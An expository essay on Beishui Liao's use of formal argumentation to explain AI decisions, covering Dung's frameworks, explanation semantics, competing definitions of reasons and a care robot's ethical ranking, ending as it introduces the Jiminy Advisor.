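# Beishui Liao on formal argumentation as a way to explain AI decisions

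## Liao's proposal and the formal argumentation behind it

Formal argumentation is a field of logic and computer science that treats reasoning as a contest between arguments. A researcher writes down the arguments that bear on a question, records which ones attack which, and applies a rule that picks out those a reasoner can accept together. Beishui Liao proposes using formal argumentation to explain the decisions of AI systems. For example, a system that refuses someone a loan should show the arguments for and against refusing, and why the arguments for refusing prevailed.

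Liao is a professor of logic and computer science at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China, and co-directs a laboratory that Zhejiang shares with the University of Luxembourg, according to the International Workshop on Argumentation and Applications, where Liao gave a keynote in November 2025. Liao has developed much of the theory with Leendert van der Torre of the University of Luxembourg, and has worked on machine ethics with Michael Anderson of the University of Hartford and Susan Leigh Anderson of the University of Connecticut.

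### Arguments that attack one another

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out the mathematics that Liao builds on. (Reasoning is nonmonotonic when new information can overturn an old conclusion.) Dung's basic object is the argumentation framework, which consists only of a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. Dung deliberately leaves out what the arguments are about and how they are constructed.

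A simple case is a chain in which *a* attacks *b* and *b* attacks *c*. Suppose *c* is "grant the loan, because the applicant has never missed a repayment", *b* is "that repayment record belongs to someone else with the same name", and *a* is "the identity number on the record is the applicant's own". Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin work through the abstract pattern in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*. The three arguments can't all be accepted, because they conflict. Accepting none would be too cautious, because nothing attacks *a*. So *a* is accepted and *b* is rejected, which allows *c* to be accepted because *b* was its only attacker.

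What *a* does for *c* is defence. A set of arguments defends an argument when it attacks every attacker of that argument. An argument with no attackers needs no help, so even the empty set defends it. An extension is a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together under a stated rule, and Dung's most cautious rule works by repetition: start with nothing, add every argument that the current set defends, and carry on until the set stops growing. If F(S) stands for all the arguments that S defends, the chain gives:

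- F(∅) = {*a*}
- F({*a*}) = {*a*, *c*}
- F({*a*, *c*}) = {*a*, *c*}

The set has stopped growing, so {*a*, *c*} is the grounded extension. A preferred extension is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together defend every member, provided no bigger set containing it also meets both conditions. In the chain, this is also {*a*, *c*}. The two extensions match because the attacks in the chain never run in a circle, and in such cases all the standard rules agree on a single extension, as Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) point out in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*.

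When attacks do form a cycle, the rules can give different results. The standard example is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Dung represents this as two arguments that attack each other, one concluding that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker and the other that he is not because he is a Republican. Both arguments have an attacker, so the cautious procedure accepts neither and the grounded extension is empty. But each argument defends itself by attacking its only attacker, so there are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments. Liao and colleagues call an argument sceptically justified if every extension contains it, and credulously justified if only some do. Under the preferred rule, both Nixon arguments are only credulously justified.

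The same pattern appears when a machine has to act. Liao (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations, Basic Characteristics and Methods of Machine Ethics*, considers the norms that a patient should take medicine when it is due and that a patient in an emergency should not take it. If an emergency occurs when medicine is due, one extension contains the duty to take it and another contains the duty not to. This is Liao's formal account of an ethical dilemma. Ranking the norms or using a procedure to combine the views of the people affected could resolve the conflict, but the attacks alone cannot. The attacks also explain little, because the only reason they provide for accepting either side is that it attacks the other, which is true of both. Liao and van der Torre's explanation semantics, a rule that assigns to each accepted argument the set of arguments that is the reason for accepting it,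 has to handle this kind of circularity.

Sometimes a further argument breaks the tie. Dung's opening example, which illustrates the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, shows how this happens and what can go wrong. Two people from warring countries argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first says, "Your government doesn't recognise mine," and the second replies, "Yours doesn't recognise mine either." These two arguments form a Nixon diamond. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would excuse the refusal to recognise it. Nothing attacks this new argument, so it enters the grounded extension at once, and at the next step it brings in the first speaker's original complaint.

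But the terrorism charge wins here only because nobody answered it. If the second speaker denies it and nobody replies, the exchange returns to deadlock. Acceptance depends on which arguments someone has put in the framework, so an accepted argument can still be false. Baroni and colleagues similarly warn against treating the abstract theory as self-sufficient. Dung's theory covers only the computing of extensions, while a full application also requires someone to build the arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge beforehand and to read off the conclusions afterwards.

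### The case for explaining by argument

Liao's case is spread across several papers and talks and has three premises. The first is that people need to inspect the grounds of a machine's decision. The second is that justifications, which give the grounds for a conclusion rather than a trace of the steps that led to it, change users' attitudes more than other kinds of explanation do. The third is that argumentation produces justifications.

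In an article on machine ethics, Liao argues that machines' decisions need to be open to inspection because machines have no consciousness and cannot bear responsibility, so their decisions carry out people's ethical views. With a self-driving car, those people include regulators, manufacturers, passengers and pedestrians, who want different things. If nobody can explain the car's decision, it is hard to tell whose views shaped it or who should answer for the result. Liao also describes a company whose own norms let it gather more user data without consent once it finds signs of a serious threat to society, but which does business in Europe, where data protection law forbids this. However a machine settles the conflict, a user whose data are at stake has good reason to ask which norm prevailed and why.

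Liao wants such an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it cites what in fact produced the decision. Liao argues that large language models don't guarantee this, because a model's explanation is the same kind of output as its answer, and no higher-level mechanism checks either. The article gives a second reason for explanations, which is that people will not accept or trust machine decisions without them. This aim differs from checking, because a fluent explanation can win trust while making checking harder.

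### What Ye and Johnson found

The premise about attitudes rests on one experiment, which Liao and van der Torre (2020) cite in the opening lines of *Explanation Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*. Liao had already used it with the Andersons two years before. Ye and Johnson (1995) report the experiment in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. They studied expert systems, programs that imitate the advice of a human specialist. In a laboratory, twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated system that performed auditing tasks.

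The system gave three kinds of explanation. A trace lists the steps from the data to the conclusion, a justification gives the rationale behind those steps, and a strategy explanation describes the general plan for solving the problem. Ye and Johnson studied how the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions changed, and found that explanations could make its advice more acceptable. Justification was the most effective type at changing attitudes.

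This finding is about persuasion, and it leaves open whether the auditors understood the system any better or could tell its good advice from its bad. Higher acceptance is welcome only if the advice is sound. If the system had made a mistake, a justification that helped auditors inspect the grounds for its advice should have lowered acceptance, because more of them would have seen the flaw.

Ye and Johnson expect their results to carry over to fields like auditing, where decisions require judgement, have large consequences, and are hard to verify. Liao would most like to have explanations in these fields. A convincing justification for a wrong answer would also do the most harm there, since users have little else to judge the answer by.

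Some evidence suggests that justifications work partly by creating a general impression. A dissertation on expert systems, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, found that whether a system gave justifications influenced users' ratings even of things the justifications did not affect, such as ease of use. Justifications may therefore also make bad advice look sound.

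The result is still useful. Users who ignore good advice gain nothing from it, and twenty working professionals are better participants than twenty undergraduates, though the sample is small and drawn from a single line of work. But Liao needs evidence that justifications help people check a decision, and Ye and Johnson's evidence is that they help people agree with one. A more informative experiment would plant errors in the advice and count how many users catch them with a justification, with a trace, and with no explanation.

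Liao's preference for justification is probably defensible even without the experiment. Someone who wants to contest a refused loan needs to know the grounds for the refusal, which a list of processing steps may not include. This is a reason to give people justifications whether or not doing so changes their attitudes.

### From arguments to justifications

Liao and van der Torre treat producing justifications as a known strength of argumentation. They say it can explain a claim through justification, dialogue, or dispute trees, which lay out an argument, the attacks on it and the replies. The loan example supports their view, since the accepted set {*a*, *c*} contains both the reason for granting the loan and the answer to the one objection.

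It does so, however, only because the letters stand for arguments with content. Without that content, the explanation would be "*c* stands because *a* attacks *b*", which no applicant would accept as a reason. Liao recognizes this and, in the abstract of a talk on AI ethics, *Argumentation-based justification and explanation in AI ethics*, defines the reasons for an action by the arguments for and against it, using their premises and conclusions as well as which argument defeats which. Ye and Johnson's justifications did not display rival arguments, so even the attitude effect may not transfer to the kind of explanation Liao proposes.

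Liao and colleagues also state that justifying a decision requires a formal representation of the knowledge that went into it. A machine-learning system rarely has its knowledge in that form, so somebody has to extract it and write it out as rules and assumptions before there are any arguments to show. Much of the practical difficulty lies in that step. A mistake there carries over into the explanation, and the extensions will look just as orderly as they would without it.

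### The programme

In a 2023 talk, *Logics for the New Generation of AI*, Liao said that machine learning had been hugely successful on data-heavy tasks in closed environments but was held back by a lack of explainability, the difficulty of ethical alignment (getting a system's conduct to match human values) and weak cognitive reasoning. The strongest models now reason very well, so the last criticism is out of date, but explainability is still a problem because a system that reasons well can leave its users with no way to check why it decided as it did.

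Argumentation is supposed to help because it was designed to handle disagreement and can incorporate preferences, weights and probabilities. According to the machine-ethics article, explicit, hand-written knowledge is easy to explain but hard to collect, especially across cultures. Systems that learn from people's judgements avoid that work but leave the values behind the judgements unstated. Liao therefore proposes combining the two approaches rather than replacing machine learning with argumentation.

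The November 2025 keynote, "Argumentation Enabled Explainable AI", presented the combinations tried so far. Its abstract, which the International Workshop on Argumentation and Applications published, puts explanation semantics among the foundations and then highlights three approaches:

- For high-risk decisions, the system learns logical rules from examples and turns them into arguments built on explicit assumptions. Liao's work on a care robot belongs here.
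- For fake-news detection, a machine-learning model that tracks its own confidence works together with quantitative argumentation, in which arguments carry numerical strengths.
- For language models, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning are meant to bring the model's inferences into line with formal argumentation.

According to the abstract, argumentation provides transparency in all these settings, but its value as an explanation depends on the role the arguments play in each system. If the argumentation framework itself determines the decision, citing the winning arguments gives a faithful explanation almost by construction. If a trained model decides and a separate method supplies the arguments afterwards, the explanation is post hoc, and someone still has to show that the arguments match what the model did. Liao's own objection applies again to language models, because the arguments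 a model writes are the same kind of output as its answer. They need an independent check, such as a separate program that computes which arguments stand.

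## How explanation semantics gives the reasons for accepting an argument

An extension doesn't record why any argument is in it, so the reason has to be worked out from the attacks. In 2020 Liao and van der Torre proposed an explanation semantics, which takes an argumentation framework and returns its extensions with a label on every accepted argument. The label is the set of arguments that explains why the argument is accepted. Removing the labels leaves ordinary extensions. If these are exactly the preferred extensions, for example, the explanation semantics explains the preferred rule.

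A simplified version of their opening example shows how labels can distinguish different reasons for accepting the same argument. Arguments *a* and *b* attack each other, *c* and *d* attack each other, and *b* also attacks *c*. The preferred extensions are {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*}. Argument *d* appears in two of them, for different reasons. A reasoner who accepts *b* has to reject *c*, the only argument attacking *d*, so *d* gets the label {*b*}. A reasoner who accepts *a* can still choose either *c* or *d*. If they choose *d*, its label is {*d*}, because a freely chosen argument is labelled with itself.

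Both sides of the Nixon diamond get this kind of label. "Accept that Nixon is a pacifist because you accept that Nixon is a pacifist" is accurate, because the framework contains no other reason, but it doesn't help someone who wanted one. The label does show where somebody made a choice that the arguments did not force.

### The seven principles

The definition alone allows any set of arguments to serve as a label. Liao and van der Torre therefore propose seven principles that a sensible labelling might obey:

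- Uniqueness: within an extension, each accepted argument has exactly one label.
- Acceptance: a label contains only arguments from the same extension.
- Indirect defence: if one starts from the label and keeps adding whatever the arguments collected so far defend, the labelled argument eventually turns up.
- Direct defence: the label defends the argument in a single step, by attacking all its attackers.
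- Minimality: no smaller part of the label would pass the test of indirect defence.
- Transitivity: if *b* is in the label of *a*, then everything in the label of *b* is in the label of *a* too.
- Explanation inheritance: each reason in the label of *a* also appears in the label of some accepted argument that attacks an attacker of *a*. Reasons have to arrive through an immediate defender.

As before, let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. For a label R, let F₀ = F(R) and Fₙ₊₁ = F(R ∪ Fₙ). The direct defence principle requires the labelled argument to be in F₀, while the indirect defence principle requires only that it be in some Fₙ.

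Liao and van der Torre prove that Dung's standard rules (grounded, preferred, complete and stable) can always satisfy the first four principles at once, and likewise uniqueness, acceptance, indirect defence and minimality. However, direct defence and minimality sometimes cannot both be satisfied.

The paper also states that one can always add transitivity, and then explanation inheritance, to the combination that includes minimality. As printed, this seems to be wrong. Suppose *p* and *q* attack each other, *r* and *s* attack each other, *r* attacks *q*, and *p* attacks *t*. One preferred extension is {*q*, *s*, *t*}. The only attacker of *t* is *p*, which *q* attacks, so the only minimal label for *t* is {*q*}. The attackers of *q* are *p* and *r*. *q* itself attacks *p*, but only *s* attacks *r*, so the only minimal label for *q* is {*q*, *s*}. Transitivity then requires the label of *t*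 to include *s*, which minimality forbids. The published proof replaces *q* with *q*'s own label and assumes that the result is still minimal, which is false here. The claim can probably be repaired, for example by comparing a label only with smaller labels that also respect transitivity.

### Four arguments in a circle

In the four-cycle, *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c*, *c* attacks *d* and *d* attacks *a*. The preferred extensions are {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*}. Arguments *a* and *c* are like two job references, and *b* and *d* are like complaints against them. Each reference rebuts the only complaint against the other.

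Take {*a*, *c*}. Argument *c* defends *a* directly. But {*a*} also works as a label for *a*, by a detour: *a* defends *c*, and *c* then defends *a*. The same holds the other way round, so each argument has two possible minimal labels and there are four minimal labellings. They fare differently under the remaining principles:

| Label of *a* | Label of *c* | Direct defence | Transitivity | Explanation inheritance |
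|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | {*a*} | no | yes | yes |
| {*c*} | {*c*} | no | yes | yes |
| {*a*} | {*c*} | no | yes | no |
| {*c*} | {*a*} | yes | no | no |

The only direct labelling is circular, accepting *a* because of *c* and *c* because of *a*. Transitivity rules it out because the label of *a* contains *c* but not *c*'s own reason. Liao and van der Torre explain the conflict by showing that, given uniqueness, acceptance, indirect defence and minimality, transitivity forces every argument that serves as a reason to appear in its own label. Otherwise, its own label would already provide the needed reasons, and it could be deleted from the other label, contrary to minimality.

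Explanation inheritance then leaves the labellings that trace both arguments to *a* or both to *c*. Nothing in the framework favours either one, though both look tidier than the circular labelling. An employer who learns that both references are sound "because of the first" learns less than one who sees that each depends on the other. The complaints support each other in the same way, and the circular labelling makes it easier to see that they could have been accepted instead of the references.

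Liao and van der Torre list only the circular labelling as direct for {*a*, *c*}, but their definition allows four direct labellings of this extension. Direct defence requires a label to contain enough arguments for the defence but doesn't exclude extra ones, so the label {*a*, *c*} defends *a* just as {*c*} does. Liao and van der Torre evidently mean the smallest labels that defend an argument in one step, which is sensible but differs from minimality as they define it.

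### Five arguments in a line

Cycles are where one would expect trouble. The simple chain in which *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c*, *c* attacks *d* and *d* attacks *e* is more revealing. The loan dispute, with two more turns added, has this form:

- *e*: grant the loan, because the applicant has never missed a repayment.
- *d*: that repayment record belongs to someone else with the same name.
- *c*: the identity number on the record is the applicant's own.
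- *b*: a clerk typed that number in by hand and may have got it wrong.
- *a*: a scanner read the number straight from the applicant's passport.

The only extension is {*a*, *c*, *e*}. With the smallest direct labels, *a* has the empty label because nothing attacks it, *c* has {*a*}, and *e* has {*c*}. So the bank should grant the loan because the identity number is the applicant's own. That is a reasonable answer, though it leaves out the worry about the clerk. (The paper calls this the only labelling that meets the first four principles. Counting the oversized labels, there are 128.)

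Adding minimality makes the labels of *a*, *c* and *e* empty. Starting from the empty set, one adds *a*, which has no attackers, then *c*, then *e*. The empty set therefore satisfies indirect defence for all three arguments, and no label can be smaller. Liao and van der Torre prove more generally that if a labelling satisfies uniqueness, acceptance, indirect defence and minimality, then every argument in the grounded extension has an empty label.

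This result is awkward for a theory of explanation because it leaves no stated reason for the conclusions that even the most cautious reasoner accepts. The minimal label makes more sense as a description of what a reasoner has to choose beyond what the framework already settles. In the loan example there is nothing left to choose, which might interest an auditor, but the applicant wanted to know how the objections were answered.

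### Root reasons

Another option is to follow the defences back to where they start. In the earlier paper *Defense semantics of argumentation*, Liao and van der Torre (2017) distinguished direct reasons from root reasons. They used pairs (*x*, *y*) in which *x* attacks at least one attacker of *y*, though perhaps not all of them, which is a weaker relation than defence proper. Chaining these pairs leads back to the roots, which are arguments that have no attackers or that defend themselves. In the loan chain the pairs are (*a*, *c*) and (*c*, *e*), so the direct reason for *e* is *c* and the root reason is *a*.

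Knowing the roots helps someone who wants to contest a decision. Liao and van der Torre compare a framework in which *a* attacks *b* and *b* attacks *c* with one in which *a* attacks *b* and *c* is unconnected to either. Both have the extension {*a*, *c*}, so only the reasons for accepting the arguments distinguish them. A critic can overturn *c* by attacking *a* in the first framework but not in the second, where *c* doesn't depend on *a*.

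The definition has since changed. In 2020, Liao and van der Torre turned root reasons into labels, but counted only arguments that defend themselves, directly or through others. No argument in the loan chain does this, so the root label of *e* is empty. By 2024 the root reason for *e* had become ⊤, a placeholder for something that is always accepted. It shows that the defence of *e* ends in an undisputed argument, but doesn't identify that argument. The 2017 version is the most useful of the three for an applicant, because it at least points to the passport scan. Even so, "the bank should grant the loan because a scanner read the passport" would puzzle anyone who had not seen the steps in between.

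### From pairs to triples

The pair (*a*, *c*) also leaves out the attacker that *a* defended *c* against. *Defense semantics of argumentation* (Liao and van der Torre, 2023) replaced pairs with triples (*x*, *y*, *z*), meaning that *x* defends *z* against the attacker *y*. *Attack-Defense Semantics of Argumentation* (Liao and van der Torre, 2024) built the theory from these triples, defining a framework as a set of triples and an extension as a set of triples that succeed together. A triple succeeds when its defender is either ⊤ or itself defended, and other successful triples deal with any other attackers of *z*. An argument *z* with no attackers gets the triple (⊤, ⊥, *z*), where ⊥ is always rejected.

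For the loan, the extension is (⊤, ⊥, *a*), (*a*, *b*, *c*), (*c*, *d*, *e*). No argument attacks the passport scan, the scan counters the worry about the clerk, and the identity number counters the claim of mistaken identity. This comes much closer to the two-sided explanation that Liao asks for. The 2020 labels could not provide one because the acceptance principle keeps rejected arguments out of them, so an explanation of *e* can't mention *b* or *d*.

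Triples can also record which defence a speaker actually used. Suppose a proponent asserts *c*, the opponent objects with *b*, and the proponent answers with *a*. Later the proponent asserts *e*, the opponent objects with *b* again, and the proponent answers with *d* instead, perhaps because the audience is more likely to accept it. In Dung's theory, once *a* and *d* both attack *b*, each of them defends both *c* and *e*. A set of triples can contain (*a*, *b*, *c*) and (*d*, *b*, *e*) but leave out the other two combinations. This could matter a good deal for an explanation meant to be faithful, because a speaker may not have relied on every defence that was available.

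Explanation semantics also makes it possible to remove useless defences without changing which arguments are accepted. An argument *a* that attacks itself belongs to no extension, so it can't be a reason for accepting anything. Deleting *a* from the framework, however, can change the outcome. Suppose *a* attacks itself and *b*, *b* attacks *c*, and *c* attacks *d*. No rule based on Dung's notion of defence accepts any of these arguments, but if *a* were deleted, *b* and *d* would be accepted. Liao and van der Torre show that one can instead delete the triples that contain *a*. Only (*b*, *c*, *d*) remains, and it fails because nothing defends *b*, so still no argument is accepted.

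The account of root reasons in the same paper has a flaw. Let D⁺ be all the defender–defended pairs that one can get by chaining the triples in an extension D. Definition 14 then gives the root reasons for *z* as

r(*z*, D) = {*x* : (*x*, *x*) ∈ D⁺ and (*x*, *z*) ∈ D⁺} ∪ {⊤ : (⊤, *z*) ∈ D⁺}.

Example 4 applies this to six arguments in a ring, where *a* attacks *c*, *c* attacks *d*, *d* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *e*, *e* attacks *f* and *f* attacks *a*. In the extension {*a*, *d*, *e*}, *a* defends *d*, *d* defends *e* and *e* defends *a*. Chaining these relations connects each argument to itself and the other two, so the formula gives {*a*, *d*, *e*} as the root reasons for *a*, but the example gives {*a*}.

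The error affects the paper's argument, because the example is meant to show that the ring is equivalent, in its reasons for *a* and *b*, to a simple pair in which *a* and *b* attack each other. The root reason for *a* is {*a*} in the pair but {*a*, *d*, *e*} in the ring, so the equivalence fails. The 2017 paper has the same mismatch, whereas the 2020 paper works through a six-argument ring and correctly gives all three members as roots. The intended rule may have been to stop as soon as an argument turns out to defend itself. That would save the equivalence but hide the fact that *a* depends on *d* and *e*.

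### Other definitions on the same chain

Other researchers have asked the same question and mostly give longer answers. Fan and Toni (2015), in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, treat an explanation as a justification, so they leave out anything that doesn't contribute to it. Under their notion of related admissibility, an explanation is a set of arguments that do not attack one another, together defend every member, and all help, directly or indirectly, to defend the argument being explained. Every argument counts as helping to defend itself. In the loan chain, *c* defends *e* against *d*, and *a* defends *c* against *b*, so the only explanation of *e* is {*a*, *c*, *e*}.

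An example from Liao and van der Torre shows the effect of requiring relevance. An agent chooses student accommodation in London over two hotels. One hotel is not quiet, the other is fully booked, and neither is cheap. The agent also believes that London has good public transport. Nothing attacks that belief, so it belongs to the grounded extension, but it is not part of any explanation of the choice. The shortest explanation is that neither hotel is cheap. Another is that one is not quiet and the other is fully booked, and a longer one combines all these reasons. Under their definition of minimality, the label for the choice would be empty, because nothing attacks any of these facts.

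Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, distinguish sufficient reasons from necessary ones. A set is sufficient for an argument if its members are relevant to it, do not attack one another, and defend both the argument and themselves. An argument is necessary for a conclusion if it is relevant to it and belongs to every set that contains the conclusion, has no internal attacks, and defends all its members. In the chain, {*a*, *c*} is the only sufficient set for *e*, and both its members are necessary. In the London case, the hotels' prices are sufficient but not necessary, because the noise and the lack of rooms would suffice without them. The distinction is useful when disputing a decision, because refuting a reason that isn't necessary may not change the outcome.

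The condition that a sufficient set must defend its own members improves on the first version, in Borg and Bex's *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2020), which required only that the set defend the conclusion. As they applied it in their own example, {*c*} alone would have been enough for *e*, with the objection about the clerk still unanswered. Ulbricht and Wallner's strong explanations (2021) are stricter in another way, because the conclusion must remain acceptable in every smaller framework that contains the explaining set. For *e*, this again requires *a*, *c* and *e* itself.

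The answers to "why *e*?" therefore vary a great deal for so small a framework:

| Definition | Reason given for *e* |
|---|---|
| Liao and van der Torre, smallest direct label (2020) | {*c*} |
| Liao and van der Torre, minimal label (2020) | ∅ |
| Liao and van der Torre, root reason (2017) | {*a*} |
| Liao and van der Torre, root reason (2024) | {⊤} |
| Fan and Toni, related admissibility | {*a*, *c*, *e*} |
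| Borg and Bex, sufficient set | {*a*, *c*} |

The longer answers seem better suited to someone who has to check the decision, because they include every accepted argument the conclusion depends on. They still omit the objections, which only the triples include. In a framework with hundreds of arguments, a full answer could be too long to read, and a direct reason that the reader can expand one step at a time might work better. Liao and van der Torre don't test any of this on readers in their four papers.

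### Limits the authors state

Liao and van der Torre say that their approach still has to be extended to informal argument and to structured argumentation, where arguments have premises and conclusions. A label there could point to evidence or to an ethical or legal principle, which a person affected by a decision would need to see. They also leave out numerical strengths and support between arguments. The triples are based on Dung's notion of defence, and Liao and van der Torre leave other notions of defence and the application to explainable AI to later work.

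The largest gap is the explanation of rejected arguments, which Liao and van der Torre list as future work. The 2020 labels explain only why an argument is in an extension. Fan and Toni acknowledge the same limit. Sometimes one can explain the opposing argument instead. If a bank refuses a loan, for example, one can explain why the argument for refusing is accepted. In a deadlock like the Nixon diamond, though, the cautious rule accepts neither side, so there is no accepted argument to explain. Borg and Bex cover this case by collecting the attackers that the extension leaves unanswered.

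## Explaining a care robot's choice, and whether that makes anyone accountable

Liao's most detailed attempt to give the arguments concrete content concerns a robot that looks after an elderly patient. The robot runs on what the Andersons call a value-driven agent, a program that chooses its next action using an ethical ranking learned from cases. The program could rank actions but not explain the ranking, so Liao and colleagues translated its knowledge into arguments.

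### How the robot ranks its actions

The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medicine, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go back to seeking a task. It chooses in four steps:

1. It reduces its sensor data to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication".
2. A decision tree (a series of branching questions about the perceptions) gives each action a score on each of seven duties, from 2 for satisfying the duty a lot to −2 for violating it a lot. The project's ethicist supplied the examples behind the tree.
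3. The robot compares the actions in pairs, subtracting one action's scores from the other's and checking the differences against a principle of ten clauses.
4. It sorts the actions by these comparisons and performs the one at the top.

Each clause sets a lower bound on the difference between two actions for each duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences meet every bound in at least one clause. The clauses come from inductive logic programming, a technique for finding logical rules that fit a set of examples. The examples here were pairs of actions where ethicists agreed on which was preferable. The learning program starts with every bound at its minimum, then raises selected bounds until the principle yields all the ethicists' preferences and none of the reverse ones.

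In situation S1 it is time for the patient's medicine, the robot has given a reminder, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The robot's choice is to warn. The comparison with charging, under the clause called u7, goes like this:

| Duty | Warn | Charge | Difference | Bound in u7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 0 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Minimise harm to the patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
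| Maximise good to the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0) meet every bound, so warning is preferable to charging. Subtracting in the opposite order gives (0, 1, −2, 0, 0, 1, 0), which satisfies none of the ten clauses.

Scores run from −2 to 2, so no difference can be lower than −4, and a bound of −4 excludes nothing. u7 therefore ranks one action above another if it does at least one point better at minimising harm, at most one point worse on commitments, at most two points worse on good to the patient, and no worse on immobility. Scores on readiness, non-interaction and the patient's autonomy don't affect this ranking.

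### Turning the ranking into arguments

Liao and the Andersons use assumption-based argumentation, in which each argument uses rules to derive a conclusion from assumptions. Every assumption has a contrary, a statement that rules it out. One argument attacks another when it concludes the contrary of an assumption the other relies on.

For the robot, the main assumptions are that the ethical consequences of an action, meaning its seven scores, are acceptable. If v(warn) stands for this assumption about warning, two kinds of rule are enough:

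- An action rule: if v(warn) holds, then warn.
- A principle rule: if u7 and v(warn) hold, then v(charge) does not.

An action gets an action rule only if it satisfies at least one duty, which excludes reminding and engaging. The rules for the other four actions, together with six principle rules, yield ten arguments. Nothing attacks v(warn), so nothing attacks the argument for warning or the three arguments that use warning's scores to rule out charging, notifying and seeking a task. These four arguments make up the only extension.

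The explanation for warning is that the argument for it belongs to the only extension, because nothing attacks that argument's assumption. The explanation for not charging is that an accepted argument, built from u7 and v(warn), attacks the argument for charging. Liao and colleagues then restate the second explanation in terms of duties, saying that minimising harm is preferable to keeping the robot ready, even if it reduces autonomy somewhat. They leave out the duty of good to the patient because both actions violate it equally.

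The explanation for the rejected action is much better than the one for the chosen action, warning. Being told that nothing attacks warning doesn't help a relative who wants to know why the robot threatened to report her mother. The smallest direct-defence label would also be empty here. The paper's further claim that minimising harm overrides warning's violations of good to the patient and autonomy merges three comparisons. On good to the patient, warning ties with charging and does two points worse than seeking a task. Warning beats notifying the overseer because it respects autonomy more. A useful answer has to start from the alternative the relative has in mind.

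The explanation also leaves out a second clause, u10. The differences between warning and charging satisfy both u7 and u10, so deleting u7 alone would not make charging preferable. If someone persuaded the developers to drop u7 because it ignores autonomy, u10 would remain, and it ignores autonomy too.

### When the battery readings conflict

So far the robot has treated its perceptions as facts. In a second situation, its sensors report that the battery is low, fully charged and abnormal. Liao and the Andersons handle this with a separate set of arguments about the state of the world. These use one rule that a low battery is not full, and another that a full battery is not low, provided the battery is normal.

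The arguments for "not full" and "not low" attack each other, like the two sides of the Nixon diamond. The report of abnormality breaks the tie by attacking the assumption of normality on which "not low" depends. The robot therefore accepts that the battery is low and abnormal and rejects the reading that it is full. The explanation is that the report defends the low reading against the only argument that attacks it.

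This is easy to follow, and it reveals a questionable choice in the rules. They treat a fault as a reason to doubt the "full" reading but not the "low" one, though a faulty battery could presumably make either reading wrong. Whoever wrote the rules chose to treat the readings differently, perhaps because running out of power is the worse mistake.

The robot then scores its actions again. Charging now earns 2 for readiness instead of 1, but warning still beats it under u7, and the robot still warns. According to the paper, all the principle rules stay the same, but this is not quite right. Charging now beats seeking a task under u9, while seeking a task still beats charging under u4, so neither is preferable to the other.

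### What the formal result guarantees

Liao and the Andersons prove that their translation is sound and complete. An action can come first in the robot's ranking if and only if it is credulously justified in the argumentation framework, and if only one action can come first, that action is sceptically justified. The arguments should therefore justify every action the robot would choose and no others, as any faithful explanation must. The proof doesn't show that the sensors were right, that the scores suited the patient, or that the ethicists judged well.

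The result as stated also needs two conditions that the proof assumes. One concerns the shortcut of giving action rules only to actions that satisfy a duty. Suppose waiting scores zero on everything, while charging scores 1 for readiness and −2 for harm. Waiting beats charging under u7, but only charging gets an action rule, so the arguments justify charging. Giving every action a rule would fix this.

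The other condition is that preferences must not run in a circle, and under these ten clauses they can. Take three actions that differ only on readiness and good to the patient, and that all satisfy some other duty equally:

- A scores 2 for readiness and −1 for good.
- B scores −2 for readiness and 1 for good.
- C scores 0 for both.

A beats B under u9, B beats C under u4, and C beats A under u4. A sorting routine will still put one of them first, but the argumentation framework accepts none because the three attack one another in a cycle. Neither problem arises in the worked example. A developer could test for both by checking the score combinations that the decision tree can produce.

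### From a clause to a person

Accountability requires an identifiable person or body that has to answer for a decision and can be made to correct it. Suppose the patient's daughter thinks her mother was entitled to refuse the medicine. The explanation leads her to u7 and its bound of −4 for autonomy, but she can't tell from it whether anyone decided that autonomy should count for so little.

The bound could have come about in two ways. The ethicists may have considered cases in which preventing some harm justified a serious loss of autonomy, in which case the daughter can dispute that judgement with them. Or the bound may still be at its lowest value, where the learning program starts every bound, because no example required raising it. The robot is then acting on a gap in the examples, and the developers should answer for not filling it.

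Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not represented the relation between the principle and its cases, and they expect that doing so would help explain the robot's choices. It would probably improve accountability more than any refinement of the attack relation. Each bound could be listed with the cases that raised it and the names of those who judged them, and any bound that no case had affected could be marked. The scores need the same record, since the −1 for autonomy is also based on examples from the project's ethicist.

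The authors also expect that systems able to argue formally for their actions will win more trust. They tested no users themselves, and their evidence about users comes from Ye and Johnson's study, which measured persuasion.

### Tracing a decision to stakeholders

A later paper, *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to naming people. It proposes a component that advises a machine on moral questions, named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience. Each stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the law, supplies its own norms, and the system records whose norms went into each argument.

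Their main example is a smart speaker that has picked up signs of a grave danger to society. It involves the same clash as Liao's company example, between a manufacturer's norm of collecting data without permission and European data protection law, here binding on businesses in Norway. The user's norms call for protecting privacy, but also for reporting such dangers, and the law also requires the device to behave legally. Jiminy looks for a way out at four levels:

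1. It works out what each stakeholder's norms recommend separately.
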